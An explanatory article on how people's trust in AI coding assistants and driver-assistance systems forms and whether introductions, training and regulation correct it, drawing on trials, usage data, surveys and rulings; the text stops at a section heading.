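Better models could make it harder for programmers to allow for hidden faults. Suppose 20% of an assistant's programs have a fault that shows up at once, and 10% have a hidden one, independently of each other. The programmer then notices something wrong with most of the 28% of programs that are faulty. If an upgrade cuts the visible faults to 2% but leaves the hidden ones unchanged, only about 12% of programs are faulty, but the programmer notices something wrong with just one in six of those. About 98% of the programs now seem to work, although only 88% are sound.

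### Three weeks with Copilot

In summer 2023, many engineers at a large software company had access to GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the programmer types, but had not yet tried it. Butler, Suh and colleagues ran a randomised trial there (*Dear Diary*, 2024), asking some of these engineers to use Copilot for three weeks and others to carry on without it. The final analysis included 35 new users and 29 people in the control group.

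The new users came to like AI coding tools more (average agreement rose from 2.72 to 3.61) and to find them more useful (from 2.93 to 3.51). Their trust in the tools didn't change significantly. Agreement that the tools "generate correct code" rose from 2.71 to 3.0, but the increase just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

The engineers' answers before the trial fit this pattern. Of those who had used Copilot for at least a couple of weeks, 86% considered AI coding tools useful, compared with 44% of those with little or no experience. But only about 20% of either group trusted the code, and most were neutral. Regular use seems to have convinced engineers that the tools were useful without increasing their trust in the code.

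However, the trial was too small to rule out a modest rise in trust. If answers about trust varied as much as answers about correct code, a real rise of 0.3 points would have been statistically significant only about half the time. The researchers also didn't measure how often Copilot's suggestions were correct in these engineers' work. Unchanged trust could therefore mean that the engineers had judged Copilot about right from the start, or that three weeks of use had not corrected a mistaken view.

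After three weeks with Copilot, engineers agreed more strongly that they had a unique set of technical skills. Agreement rose by almost exactly as much among engineers in the control group, who hadn't used the tool, so the increase may not be an effect of seeing its limits.

Participants' diaries give some idea of why they stayed cautious. One called the suggestions "deceivingly smart" because they were nearly right but missed something basic. Another saw Copilot correctly create a new identifier for an entry in a file, then copy one from a neighbouring entry the next time. "Now I don't know if I can trust it," this engineer wrote, adding that Copilot therefore wouldn't save much time.

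Many also thought they were getting more done, but the company's records of code changes and working time showed no statistically significant effect. Three weeks may have been too short, since some participants spent much of that time in meetings or on other work. About a quarter of the treatment group never used the tools, and a quarter of the control group tried them. The researchers excluded these people and anyone who skipped the final survey, so the remaining groups were no longer fully randomized.

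### From one lecture to a ten-day project

Shah and colleagues followed 71 computer science students in San Diego in 2025, about half of whom had never used Copilot. The students rated their trust in Copilot before and after a lecture in which they learned how it works, watched demonstrations and used it on a small task for about 15 minutes. They rated their trust again after a project in which they had ten days to add a feature to an existing program of about 23,500 lines.

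After the lecture, 49% of students said their trust had risen and 17% said it had fallen. After the project, which was harder, 39% reported a rise and 37% a fall. Of the 35 students whose trust had risen after the lecture, 14 said it fell during the project and 17 said it rose further.

The students' reasons suggest they had seen different samples of Copilot's work. Among those whose trust rose during the project, 57% mentioned correct code, while 54% of those whose trust fell mentioned incorrect code. More than a third of all students wrote that Copilot needs a competent programmer, often because they had to do part of the task themselves. One said Copilot couldn't find the right file even after receiving the entire program, so they had to find it themselves. A short classroom exercise would probably not have revealed that problem.

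Students' ratings of their overall trust in Copilot changed much less than their own accounts suggest. The average rose from 2.96 out of 5 before the lecture to 3.08 after it and 3.15 after the project, and neither increase was statistically significant. Their agreement that they knew what Copilot would do next because they understood how it behaved rose more, from 2.59 to 3.58 during the lecture. The study didn't test whether students could predict Copilot's behaviour any better. It also had no control group and can't separate the effect of using Copilot from the effect of the teaching.

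### Beliefs about time saved

A programmer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measured this in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 16 experienced developers, who did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years.

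The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now long out of date.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. At that rate, a job that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, but the developer would believe it had taken 48 minutes.

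The trial measured beliefs about speed, not reliability. A developer could know how often AI code goes wrong and still underestimate how long it takes to fix. Of the 16 participants, 93% had already used language models, typically for tens to hundreds of hours, although only 44% had used Cursor. The result is therefore weak evidence about first impressions, but it suggests that experience alone may not correct a mistaken belief about time.

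The developers could hardly have worked out the true effect from their own tasks. Each did about fifteen, roughly half of them with AI. If about two thirds of tasks take between half and twice the typical time, and AI adds 19% to the time every task takes, about three in ten developers will still find that their AI tasks went faster on average. METR could detect the slowdown because it combined all 16 developers' results and adjusted for how hard the developers had expected each task to be.

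In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the raw results in February 2026 but considers them unreliable:

| Developers | Effect of AI on time taken | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025: 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
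| Late 2025: 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks for that reason. One said they avoided submitting jobs that would take them twenty hours alone but that AI could finish in two. The experiment was therefore missing many of the people and tasks that AI probably helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put more people off. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

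METR concluded that AI had probably begun to speed developers up by early 2026, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. A developer who wrongly believed in spring 2025 that AI was saving them 20% of their time might therefore have been about right a year later without learning anything, because the tools had improved.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and managers, between February and April 2026, and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. Speed and value differ because AI leads people to do things that weren't worth doing before. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week,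 even though the project hardly needed one.

METR doubts that the answers are accurate. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. The researchers could examine public work from two of them, and both seemed to have overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, during the first trial, which found a slowdown. They may have been right, since they were not the people in the trial and were answering a different question. Still, there is no sign that another year of use had made people more doubtful about the earlier tools.

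METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. The researchers suspect their colleagues had lowered their estimates because they knew about the first trial. If so, reading about a measured result lowered estimates in a way that everyday use did not. But METR staff may instead have overcorrected, or AI may speed up their work less than it does other groups' work.

Belief in AI's benefits can also persist while the work becomes less pleasant. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. The engineers consistently felt more productive with AI, but the effects they reported on their concentration and mental effort got worse. They were spending less time writing code and more effort directing the AI and checking and correcting its output. Only engineers who were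 using an assistant could take part, so the results leave out anyone who had stopped using one.

### Letting the agent work alone

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read files, edit them and run commands. By default it asks for permission before each action, but users can turn on auto-approval to let it proceed without asking. Auto-approval is therefore a form of reliance that Anthropic can observe directly.

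Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them, while people who had reached about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions among experienced users as a change in how people supervise. People who approve every step can refuse a bad one, so they have little need to interrupt, but people who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. The rise is some evidence that experienced users are still watching, although not every interruption corrects a mistake. In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

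Growing trust is only one possible reason for the rise in auto-approval. The setting is off by default, and some new users may not have found it or got round to changing it. Someone who trusted the agent completely on the first day would still look cautious in the data until they turned auto-approval on.

The same pattern could also arise if users who don't auto-approve are more likely to give up on the tool. For example, 20 of 100 new users might auto-approve everything from the start while the other 80 never do. If 12 of the 20 and 16 of the 80 reach their 750th session, the rate of auto-approval rises from 20% to 43% even though nobody has changed their habits. Users who get that far are certainly unusual. Anthropic published the data on February 18, 2026, and they cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day.

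The agent was also improving. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on the hardest tasks from Anthropic's own staff doubled, and they went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3. Users often had a better model by their 750th session than in their first, so they may have been right to supervise it less. Anthropic could test this by comparing new and experienced users in the same week, when both had access to the same models. Following the same people from their first session would show how much of the rise came from others dropping out.

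None of these figures shows whether users trusted the agent too much or too little. Anthropic argues that its models can handle more independence than people give them, and cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But that estimate is for a 50% success rate, and a tool that fails at a task half the time still needs checking. Anthropic also cautions that METR's estimate isn't directly comparable with its own usage figures. A developer who auto-approves every action may still read all the changes and run the tests afterwards, so the setting may be a poor guide to how carefully they check.

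### Who gets a good first session

How well an agent seems to work depends partly on who is using it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier rated how much the user in each session seemed to know about the task, which is different from experience with Claude Code or skill at programming. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must follow counts as an expert on that task.

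Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. A session counted as a verified success if the user was judged to have achieved their aim and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. On a looser measure that included partial success, the rates were 77% for novices and 91–92% for the others.

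If each session were an independent trial, 73% of novices would have at least one complete failure in their first five sessions, compared with a little over a third of more knowledgeable users. The two groups could so form different opinions of the same agent, and both could be right about how well it works for them. But a novice would be wrong to assume that the agent works equally badly for everyone, or that it would still work badly for them once they knew the subject better.

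Novices were also more likely to give up. Of the sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' ended in failure without a line of code, compared with 5–7% of everyone else's. Anthropic counted abandoned sessions, not people who stopped using the product, so some of these users may have returned later. If they didn't, this would be another case of the hot stove effect.

The difference in verified success probably overstates how much expertise helps. The classifier judged expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify, and passing tests counted as evidence of success. So users who ask for tests are more likely to be rated experts and to have their successes counted as verified. Anthropic compared sessions with similar tasks, dates and types of user, which rules out some other explanations but not this one.

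Working as a programmer made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs achieved verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. But most of the evidence for success was the kind that appears quickly. Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone later used the code, so the similar rates don't show that a lawyer's program was as secure or as easy to maintain as an engineer's. A lawyer may also be less likely to notice security or maintenance problems.

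### What developers report about trust

The question-and-answer site Stack Overflow surveys tens of thousands of developers each year. Its 2025 survey found that developers were using AI more but trusting it less. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, 33% trusted it and 3% trusted it highly. Many complained about output that was almost right, which can take longer to deal with than code that plainly fails.

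Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that more than 87% of respondents now have some level of trust in AI's output, up from 31% a year earlier. Most of that jump could come from a change in the possible answers. The 2026 survey asked when people trust AI, and 14,304 of them answered:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48% |
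| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

The 87% figure includes everyone except those who don't trust AI for most tasks and the few who were unsure or don't use it. The share who trust it for "many tasks" is 23%. A developer who checks everything could have said in 2025 that they distrusted AI's accuracy, and in 2026 that they trust it when they can verify it, without changing their mind.

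A survey question about whether people view AI tools favourably allows a better comparison. Vella and Blincoe note that the favourable share fell from over 70% in earlier years to 60% in 2025, and in 2026 it was 62%. But Stack Overflow surveys different people each year, so a steady figure could hide many changes in individual opinions. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 71% of daily users view AI favourably. That doesn't show that daily use improves opinions, since people who dislike the tools have less reason to use them every day.

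The tasks developers choose to do with AI indicate how far they rely on it. In the 2026 survey, 67% of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they already knew, where they are most likely to recognise a mistake. Only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot software that customers were already using. *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) similarly reports that manual checks still determine what reaches customers.

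These habits protect developers only against faults their checks can find. Someone who trusts AI code when it is easy to verify may run the customer search from the earlier example, see the right names appear and consider the code verified. Checking whether a stranger could delete the database takes more knowledge, and a beginner may not know to check.

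## Can an introduction or training correct a first impression?

A colleague could show the beginner what to type into the customer search box to expose the flaw. Companies can similarly help new users by describing a system more soberly, listing what it can't do, or letting them see it fail where the failure does no harm.

Ideally, this help lowers trust only where the system is weak. Suppose a general warning lowers the bookkeeper's belief for every invoice from 95% to 80%, the true average. The bookkeeper would then underrate the system by 15 points on printed invoices and still overrate it by 45 on handwritten ones. A specific warning about handwriting could avoid both errors.

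### One car with two names

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, had 90 people from the Washington area drive the same Cadillac after different introductions. None had driven with Level 2 assistance before. The introductions called the car's Super Cruise system DriveAssist for half of them and AutonoDrive for the other half. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways as long as they watch the road.

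Both introductions contained the same safety information and nothing false. The DriveAssist version stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the AutonoDrive version stressed what the system could do. The AutonoDrive pictures showed a driver smiling with her hands behind her head, and the video narrator read out the limits quickly in a flat voice. Within each half, a third of the people read a printed guide, a third watched a video, and a third rode along while a researcher demonstrated the system. Everyone answered questions about what the car would do, drove about 31 miles, and then answered many of the same questions again.

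All but two of the 90 knew that they had to keep watching the road, but they disagreed about what the car could handle. Before driving, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident about 7 of 18 driving situations and about all eight situations that could lead to a collision. The system probably couldn't have prevented most of those collisions by itself. The groups also drove differently:

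| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Time with both hands away from the wheel, soon after first switching on | 61% | 81% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel, all samples | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals, all samples | 54% | 70% |
| Took more than five seconds to take back control | 6% | 23% |
| Knew after the drive that the system doesn't respond to vehicles alongside | 84% | 44% |

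The takeover figures come from a point on the route where the system handed back control without warning. Singer and Jenness tested whether people responded within four seconds and found no significant difference between the two introductions (p = 0.22). The researcher in the passenger seat often told slow drivers to take the wheel, which may have hidden a real difference.

After the drive, the groups differed significantly on only three of the eight collision situations. The gap had narrowed in the wrong direction, because the DriveAssist drivers had become more confident about five of the eight while the AutonoDrive drivers' answers had not changed significantly. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly expected the system to slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%. AutonoDrive drivers became more confident that the system could cope with heavy rain and snow, although every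 drive took place in dry daylight.

In Beggiato and Krems's simulator study, drivers given an idealised description corrected their beliefs because they ran into the problems it left out. Singer and Jenness's drivers met few problems on a quiet road, so a pleasant half hour undid some of the caution the introduction had created. Their experiment ended the same day, so nobody knows how much of that caution would have remained after a month.

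The cautious version, DriveAssist, mostly lowered confidence in general. AutonoDrive drivers tended to be more confident about all 18 driving situations, including some where their confidence was justified, which looks like a general shift. But the DriveAssist group was better at telling what the system can do from what it can't when it came to detecting other vehicles. Before the drive, everyone in both groups knew that the system responds to vehicles ahead, but far more DriveAssist drivers knew that it ignores vehicles alongside.

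The sample of 45 people for each name is large enough to support the main differences in belief and hand position. But no group received a neutral introduction, so the AutonoDrive version may have raised confidence, the DriveAssist version may have lowered it, or both. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the name, because the wording, pictures and demonstrator's manner changed with it. In the AutonoDrive group, 42% said the name made the system sound more capable than it was. The group still overestimated the system, so recognising that a name exaggerates may not do much to prevent overestimation.

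The live demonstration seems to have made people slower to react, even though it was accurate and covered the car's limits. People who had seen it kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 58% for those who read the guide and 49% for those who watched the video. They were also the least likely to take back control within four seconds. They had already watched the car drive itself for several miles without trouble, which may have made them more relaxed.

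Singer and Jenness also describe a German simulator study by Körber and others, in which the car needed less supervision than a Level 2 system. People whose introduction was designed to promote trust looked away from the road more, reacted more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash than people whose introduction was designed to lower it.

### A more impressive description

Technical details can influence people who have no way of checking them. Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, gave 42 students from computer science courses a practice job interview. Some days later, the students saw ratings of how concise and anxious their answers had been. They thought an AI had produced the ratings, but trained researchers had rated the answers by hand. Half the students read that a graduate student had built the "basic" model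 from 150 interview transcripts. The other half read that Meta had built an "advanced" model and trained it on 63 million news articles.

Students who read about the advanced model rated their own answers closer to the supposed AI's ratings (p = 0.007). When they had rated an answer before hearing about the AI, they also shifted their rating more towards the AI's (p = 0.004). They agreed more with its written advice and were more willing to apply it, but the evidence for those two differences is weaker (p = 0.031 and 0.044), and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for the six comparisons Chu and colleagues made. The groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly.

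Moving towards the ratings may have been an improvement, since trained people had produced them carefully. The description could equally have made students more likely to accept any rating, good or bad. Chu and colleagues didn't include deliberately wrong ratings, so they could not test whether it made students worse at spotting mistakes. Each group had only 21 students, who reviewed the ratings in a single session, which was probably too short for the AI's real quality to influence them more than its description did.

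Chu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which explanations prepared users for an AI's mistakes and made them more willing to accept the system. That helps a company with an imperfect product, but users can forgive mistakes in general without knowing where to expect them.

### Showing people a model's limits

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested whether people judge an AI more accurately after seeing an example of its limits. In the experiment, 418 UK adults assessed 15 predictions by an AI that checks images of moles and similar marks for skin cancer. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a score for how dependable the prediction was, and a map of the areas of the image that influenced it. For each prediction, participants rated their trust and estimated the AI's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The best estimators earned a bonus.

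Five groups received different introductions. One saw no examples, another saw two confident predictions, a third saw two unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, but was warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a lot, even though the mark on the skin was the same.

People who saw this warning gave significantly different ratings from people who saw no examples. The two groups also differed in how closely their ratings matched the AI's performance, on three of the six performance measures for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. But people who saw the warning did not differ significantly from those who saw one confident and one unconfident prediction without it, which is the most direct test of the warning. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from the examples.

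Trust fell over the 15 predictions, but the fall was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for which introduction people had received. The introduction probably can't explain the fall, because the researchers assigned people at random and every group went through the same number of predictions. More likely, the fall was small and the second analysis estimated it less precisely.

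The researchers also tried to measure whether ratings came closer to the AI's performance from one prediction to the next, but their statistical models did not produce reliable estimates. They report finding no evidence that experience improved calibration, but because this analysis failed, they cannot rule out that it did.

Each person saw one of five sets of 15 AI predictions. The set accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well people's trust ratings matched the AI's performance, while the introduction accounted for only about 3%. The researchers conclude that the cases people see matter more than what they are told beforehand. But part of the 31% would arise even if people ignored the predictions. Someone who gives every prediction a trust rating of 70 will look perfectly calibrated on a set where the AI is right 70% of the time and 20 points off on a set where it is right half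 the time. The set accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which suggests that people responded to what they saw, but not strongly.

The participants were laypeople and never found out which predictions were correct, so they also had little chance to learn from experience. The researchers compared average ratings with the AI's overall performance, so it's unclear whether any participants trusted the correct predictions more than the wrong ones.

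### Teaching drivers the limits

Drivers can act on a warning more easily because they can usually see a motorcycle or a work zone ahead. *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020) describes the experiment that Carney and colleagues used for comparison. Both groups of 39 learned the basics of adaptive cruise control, but only one received detailed information about what the system does and where it fails.

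In three situations where the system didn't respond to a hazard, informed drivers who switched it off did so sooner. The informed group also had fewer collisions, though collisions were rare in both groups. These differences can't all be attributed to the information, because the researchers had assigned drivers to groups according to a screening questionnaire. The informed drivers were also more likely to switch the system off when it was already slowing down correctly for a vehicle ahead. Such caution does little harm, but it suggests they had become warier in general as well as better informed.

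Later studies found that knowing more doesn't reliably lead to better decisions. Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding of and Performance*, ran two experiments with 60 people each, comparing written-style basics with added feedback or safety advice, and videos with training in a real car. Every kind of training improved people's knowledge, especially training with feedback on their answers. But none significantly improved their decisions in the simulator about switching off the driving assistance when it couldn't handle the situation.

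Everyone in those experiments received some training, so the results can't show how trained drivers compare with untrained ones. With only 15 or 20 people per group, the experiments could also have missed a moderate difference between training methods. Zhang and colleagues do cite a 2019 study by Boelhouwer and others in which information from owners' manuals did not help drivers decide when to take over.

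Long lists of limits may be hard to use. DeGuzman and Donmez (2022), in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, compared training about limits with training that stressed the driver's responsibility. Both lowered trust in situations where driver assistance may not work, which is where trust should fall. The two groups did not differ in what they knew or how much they intended to rely on the system.

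*Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024) reports a simulator experiment in which drivers who had learned about their responsibility took fewer long glances at another task than drivers who had learned the automation's limits or had no training. This difference appeared when there were no visible signs of trouble ahead. DeGuzman and colleagues also found that drivers who had learned the limits took over more slowly than those with no training. They may have been trying to remember whether the situation was one of the limits they had learned, though the published summary gives no reason.

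Drivers can follow a reminder of their responsibility without telling easy situations from hard ones, because they are meant to pay the same attention in both. Such a reminder suits Level 2 assistance but would be less useful to the bookkeeper, who needs to know which entries to check.

People also have to be willing to take the training. Greatbatch, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*, found that owners in focus groups had learned mainly by trial and error and disliked the idea of a demonstration by dealership staff. The researchers then put short interactive lessons in a car and let people decide whether to use them on a 107-mile drive. More than 80% of those with access completed most or all of the lessons. The researchers did not measure whether the lessons worked.

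### Practising with failures in a simulator

Simulators let drivers experience a system's limits before they meet them on the road. Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality*, gave 16 people who were new to adaptive cruise control four simulated drives, about a week apart. Each drive contained five events. Three were routine edge cases that all the drivers met, such as slow traffic or a group of cyclists. For half the drivers, the other two events were harmless, such as a row of billboards. The rest met two rarer edge cases instead, including one in which the car ahead suddenly changed lanes to pass a stopped truck.

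The drivers who met rare cases averaged 8.1 on a test of their knowledge of the system, compared with 5.8 for those who met only routine cases. The test's scale ran from −30 to 15 and heavily penalised confident mistakes. The rare-case group also trusted the system less, at 3.6 compared with 4.7. The routine-case group needed four sessions to reach the knowledge score that the other group had after one.

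The researchers tested drivers only after each drive, so the rare-case group may have learned very quickly or may have known more from the start. With eight drivers in each group, such an initial difference could easily have occurred. The gap between the groups was present after the first drive and did not change significantly, as one would expect if it had existed beforehand. Both groups' scores rose over the four sessions, although answering the same questions each time may have helped.

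Even if the extra events did teach these drivers more, the experiment can't show that rarity was the reason. The rare-case group saw 20 edge cases over the four drives and the other group saw 12, so the rare-case group may have learned more because it saw more failures, whether or not they were rare.

The drivers who knew more and trusted the system less yet switched it off less often at the routine edge cases, 15.6% of the time compared with 25.8% for the others. Pradhan and colleagues could not tell why. Perhaps, after meeting a swerving car, these drivers no longer thought slow traffic was worth reacting to.

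The drivers who met harmless events switched the system off in only 3.2% of them, so they could to some extent tell harmless events from real problems. The rare-case group met no harmless events, so there is no way to tell whether their lower trust was selective or would have led them to switch the system off unnecessarily.

Lower trust was a reasonable response to drives in which every event was a problem. On real roads, such problems may be hundreds of kilometres apart, so a driver who treated the simulator as typical would trust the system too little. Training that shows failures should therefore also teach drivers how often they happen. Pradhan and colleagues always tested drivers straight after a drive, so it is unclear whether the lessons last.

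### Learning about one kind of failure

Failures in training can make people more suspicious of one function without affecting their trust in another. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. All the students knew that the aid could fail, and during training half also experienced two failures in which it sounded no alarm. The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly before missing one, and later missed another and misdiagnosed the last.

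| What happened | Warned and had met failures | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 18% | 22% |

A warning alone did little to make students watch for missed faults. But once those students had experienced a real failure, they did nearly as well as the others. The training mattered mainly for the first failure, which can be the one that causes an accident. Its drawback was that students who had experienced failures also checked more readings when nothing was wrong. The percentages come from only about ten people in each group, but the first difference is statistically significant (p < 0.01).

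Training with missed alarms did not protect students against the wrong diagnosis at the end. Overall, 74% followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people experienced false diagnoses during training instead. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely when the aid reported no fault.

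The students had seen the alarm fail and every diagnosis turn out right, so they had reason to doubt only the alarm. Lee and See would call this selective suspicion high functional specificity. But it also means that a training session can leave people unprepared for whatever it omits. Bahner and colleagues recommend exposing people to failures of every function, which is feasible for an aid with two functions but hard to imagine for a chatbot that will attempt almost any task.

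The experiment measured the effect of training over less than two hours, so the students' caution might have faded during months without a failure. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that failures affected people more strongly than good experience did. That is a reason to expect people to remember one vivid failure for some time, though it doesn't establish how long.

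The research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that the tendency to follow faulty automation "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Bahner and colleagues' results fit this conclusion if training can reduce such errors without eliminating them. Most of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had not checked every relevant reading, and training that made them check more might have helped. But about a fifth had looked at everything they needed to prove the aid wrong and still followed its advice.

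## What should trials and first sessions disclose?

Few trial users take a training course, but all see the product's name and what's on the screen when they start. Regulators have acted against misleading names, and some require companies to explain what a system can't do. But the main rules in California and Europe don't require companies to tell drivers or ordinary chatbot users how often the product fails.

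### What Tesla may call its system

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car manufacturers and dealers, ruled on December 16, 2025 that Tesla had broken state law by marketing its driving assistance as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla's marketing had also described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". A judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV left the manufacturing licence in place and gave Tesla 60 days to address the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence.

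Tesla had already changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (February 17, 2026) confirmed that Tesla then avoided the suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its marketing in California.

Tesla's lawyer argued that the company "clearly and consistently" explained the need for supervision, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). The judge was unconvinced and, according to Electrek (2026), described a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". Singer and Jenness's experiment is some evidence against Tesla's defence, because drivers given the same safety information expected more of the car when its name and presentation stressed what it could do.

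German regulators were already calling the name "Autopilot" misleading in 2016. Tesla responded with a survey of 675 German owners and said that 98% understood what the feature does and its limits (Fortune, 2016). The survey did find that the vast majority knew they had to stay in control. But nearly all of Singer and Jenness's drivers knew that too, and many were still wrong about which hazards the car would respond to.

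In September 2026, Musk discussed FSD with the German transport minister, Steffen Bilger. Tesla offered to call it "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe (Hesse, 2026, *Teslas Fahrassistent*). The ministry had wanted a new name so that owners wouldn't think the car was autonomous (Herger, 2026, *Deutschland einigt sich mit Tesla und will FSD zeitnah genehmigen*). By October 10, Tesla's European websites used the new name, while the American one stayed the same (The Munich Eye, *Tesla renames driving software in Europe amid criticism*). Tesla had adopted the same name in China in May (Electrek, 2026, *Tesla now calls FSD ‘Tesla Assisted Driving’ in China*).

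The Netherlands and six other European countries have approved Tesla's assisted driving system, but the EU as a whole has not. Member states may vote on December 15, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026). France will vote in favour, according to Reuters' *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026). Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission still wants safety changes first.

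### What companies have to explain

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets conditions for approving vehicles with Level 2 driving assistance and has been in force since September 22, 2024. Besides the owner's manual, manufacturers have to provide free information that a non-technical reader can understand. It has to cover the driver's responsibilities, what the system can and can't do, and how the car behaves when it reaches or exceeds the system's limits. The required information doesn't include a failure rate. Manufacturers also mustn't describe the system in a way that would mislead customers about its limits or its level of automation.

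According to the regulation's introduction, the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it completely and to supervise it less over time. The regulation therefore doesn't depend on information alone. The car has to monitor the driver's hands and eyes, and above 10 km/h it must ask a driver who looks away to watch the road again after five seconds at the latest. At 100 km/h, the car covers about 140 metres in that time. (These are the original rules; the United Nations (2025) has since notified governments of amendments.)

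The car also has to inform the driver when it detects that it has reached one of its limits. This doesn't help when its sensors miss a motorcycle, so drivers have to learn about such cases in advance. But according to the introduction, neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read or understand the material.

These duties apply to the type of vehicle, so the information has to exist whether the driver bought the system, rented the car or has a free month. But the list doesn't require the manufacturer to show trial users this information before their first drive. Tesla's first big free trial was in the United States, whereas Europe, Reuters notes, has been more cautious and requires approval before a carmaker can release such a system.

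The California ruling concerned the marketing of cars, and the threatened penalty was a month without a dealer's licence. The same law might cover an advertisement for a free trial, but the ruling didn't deal with what an owner sees on the screen when the trial begins.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers free products as well as paid ones, so free trials aren't exempt. From August 2, 2026, companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious, but the Act doesn't require them to say how often the chatbot is wrong.

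The Act comes closer to requiring a failure rate for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants. The organisation using the system, such as the employer, must receive instructions that state how accurate it is and what could make it less accurate. These duties were also meant to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like hiring. Neither the bookkeeper nor a new driver gets a figure under the Act, because software that copies invoices isn't on the high-risk list and road vehicles are largely left to the rules on vehicle approval.

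### What new users see now

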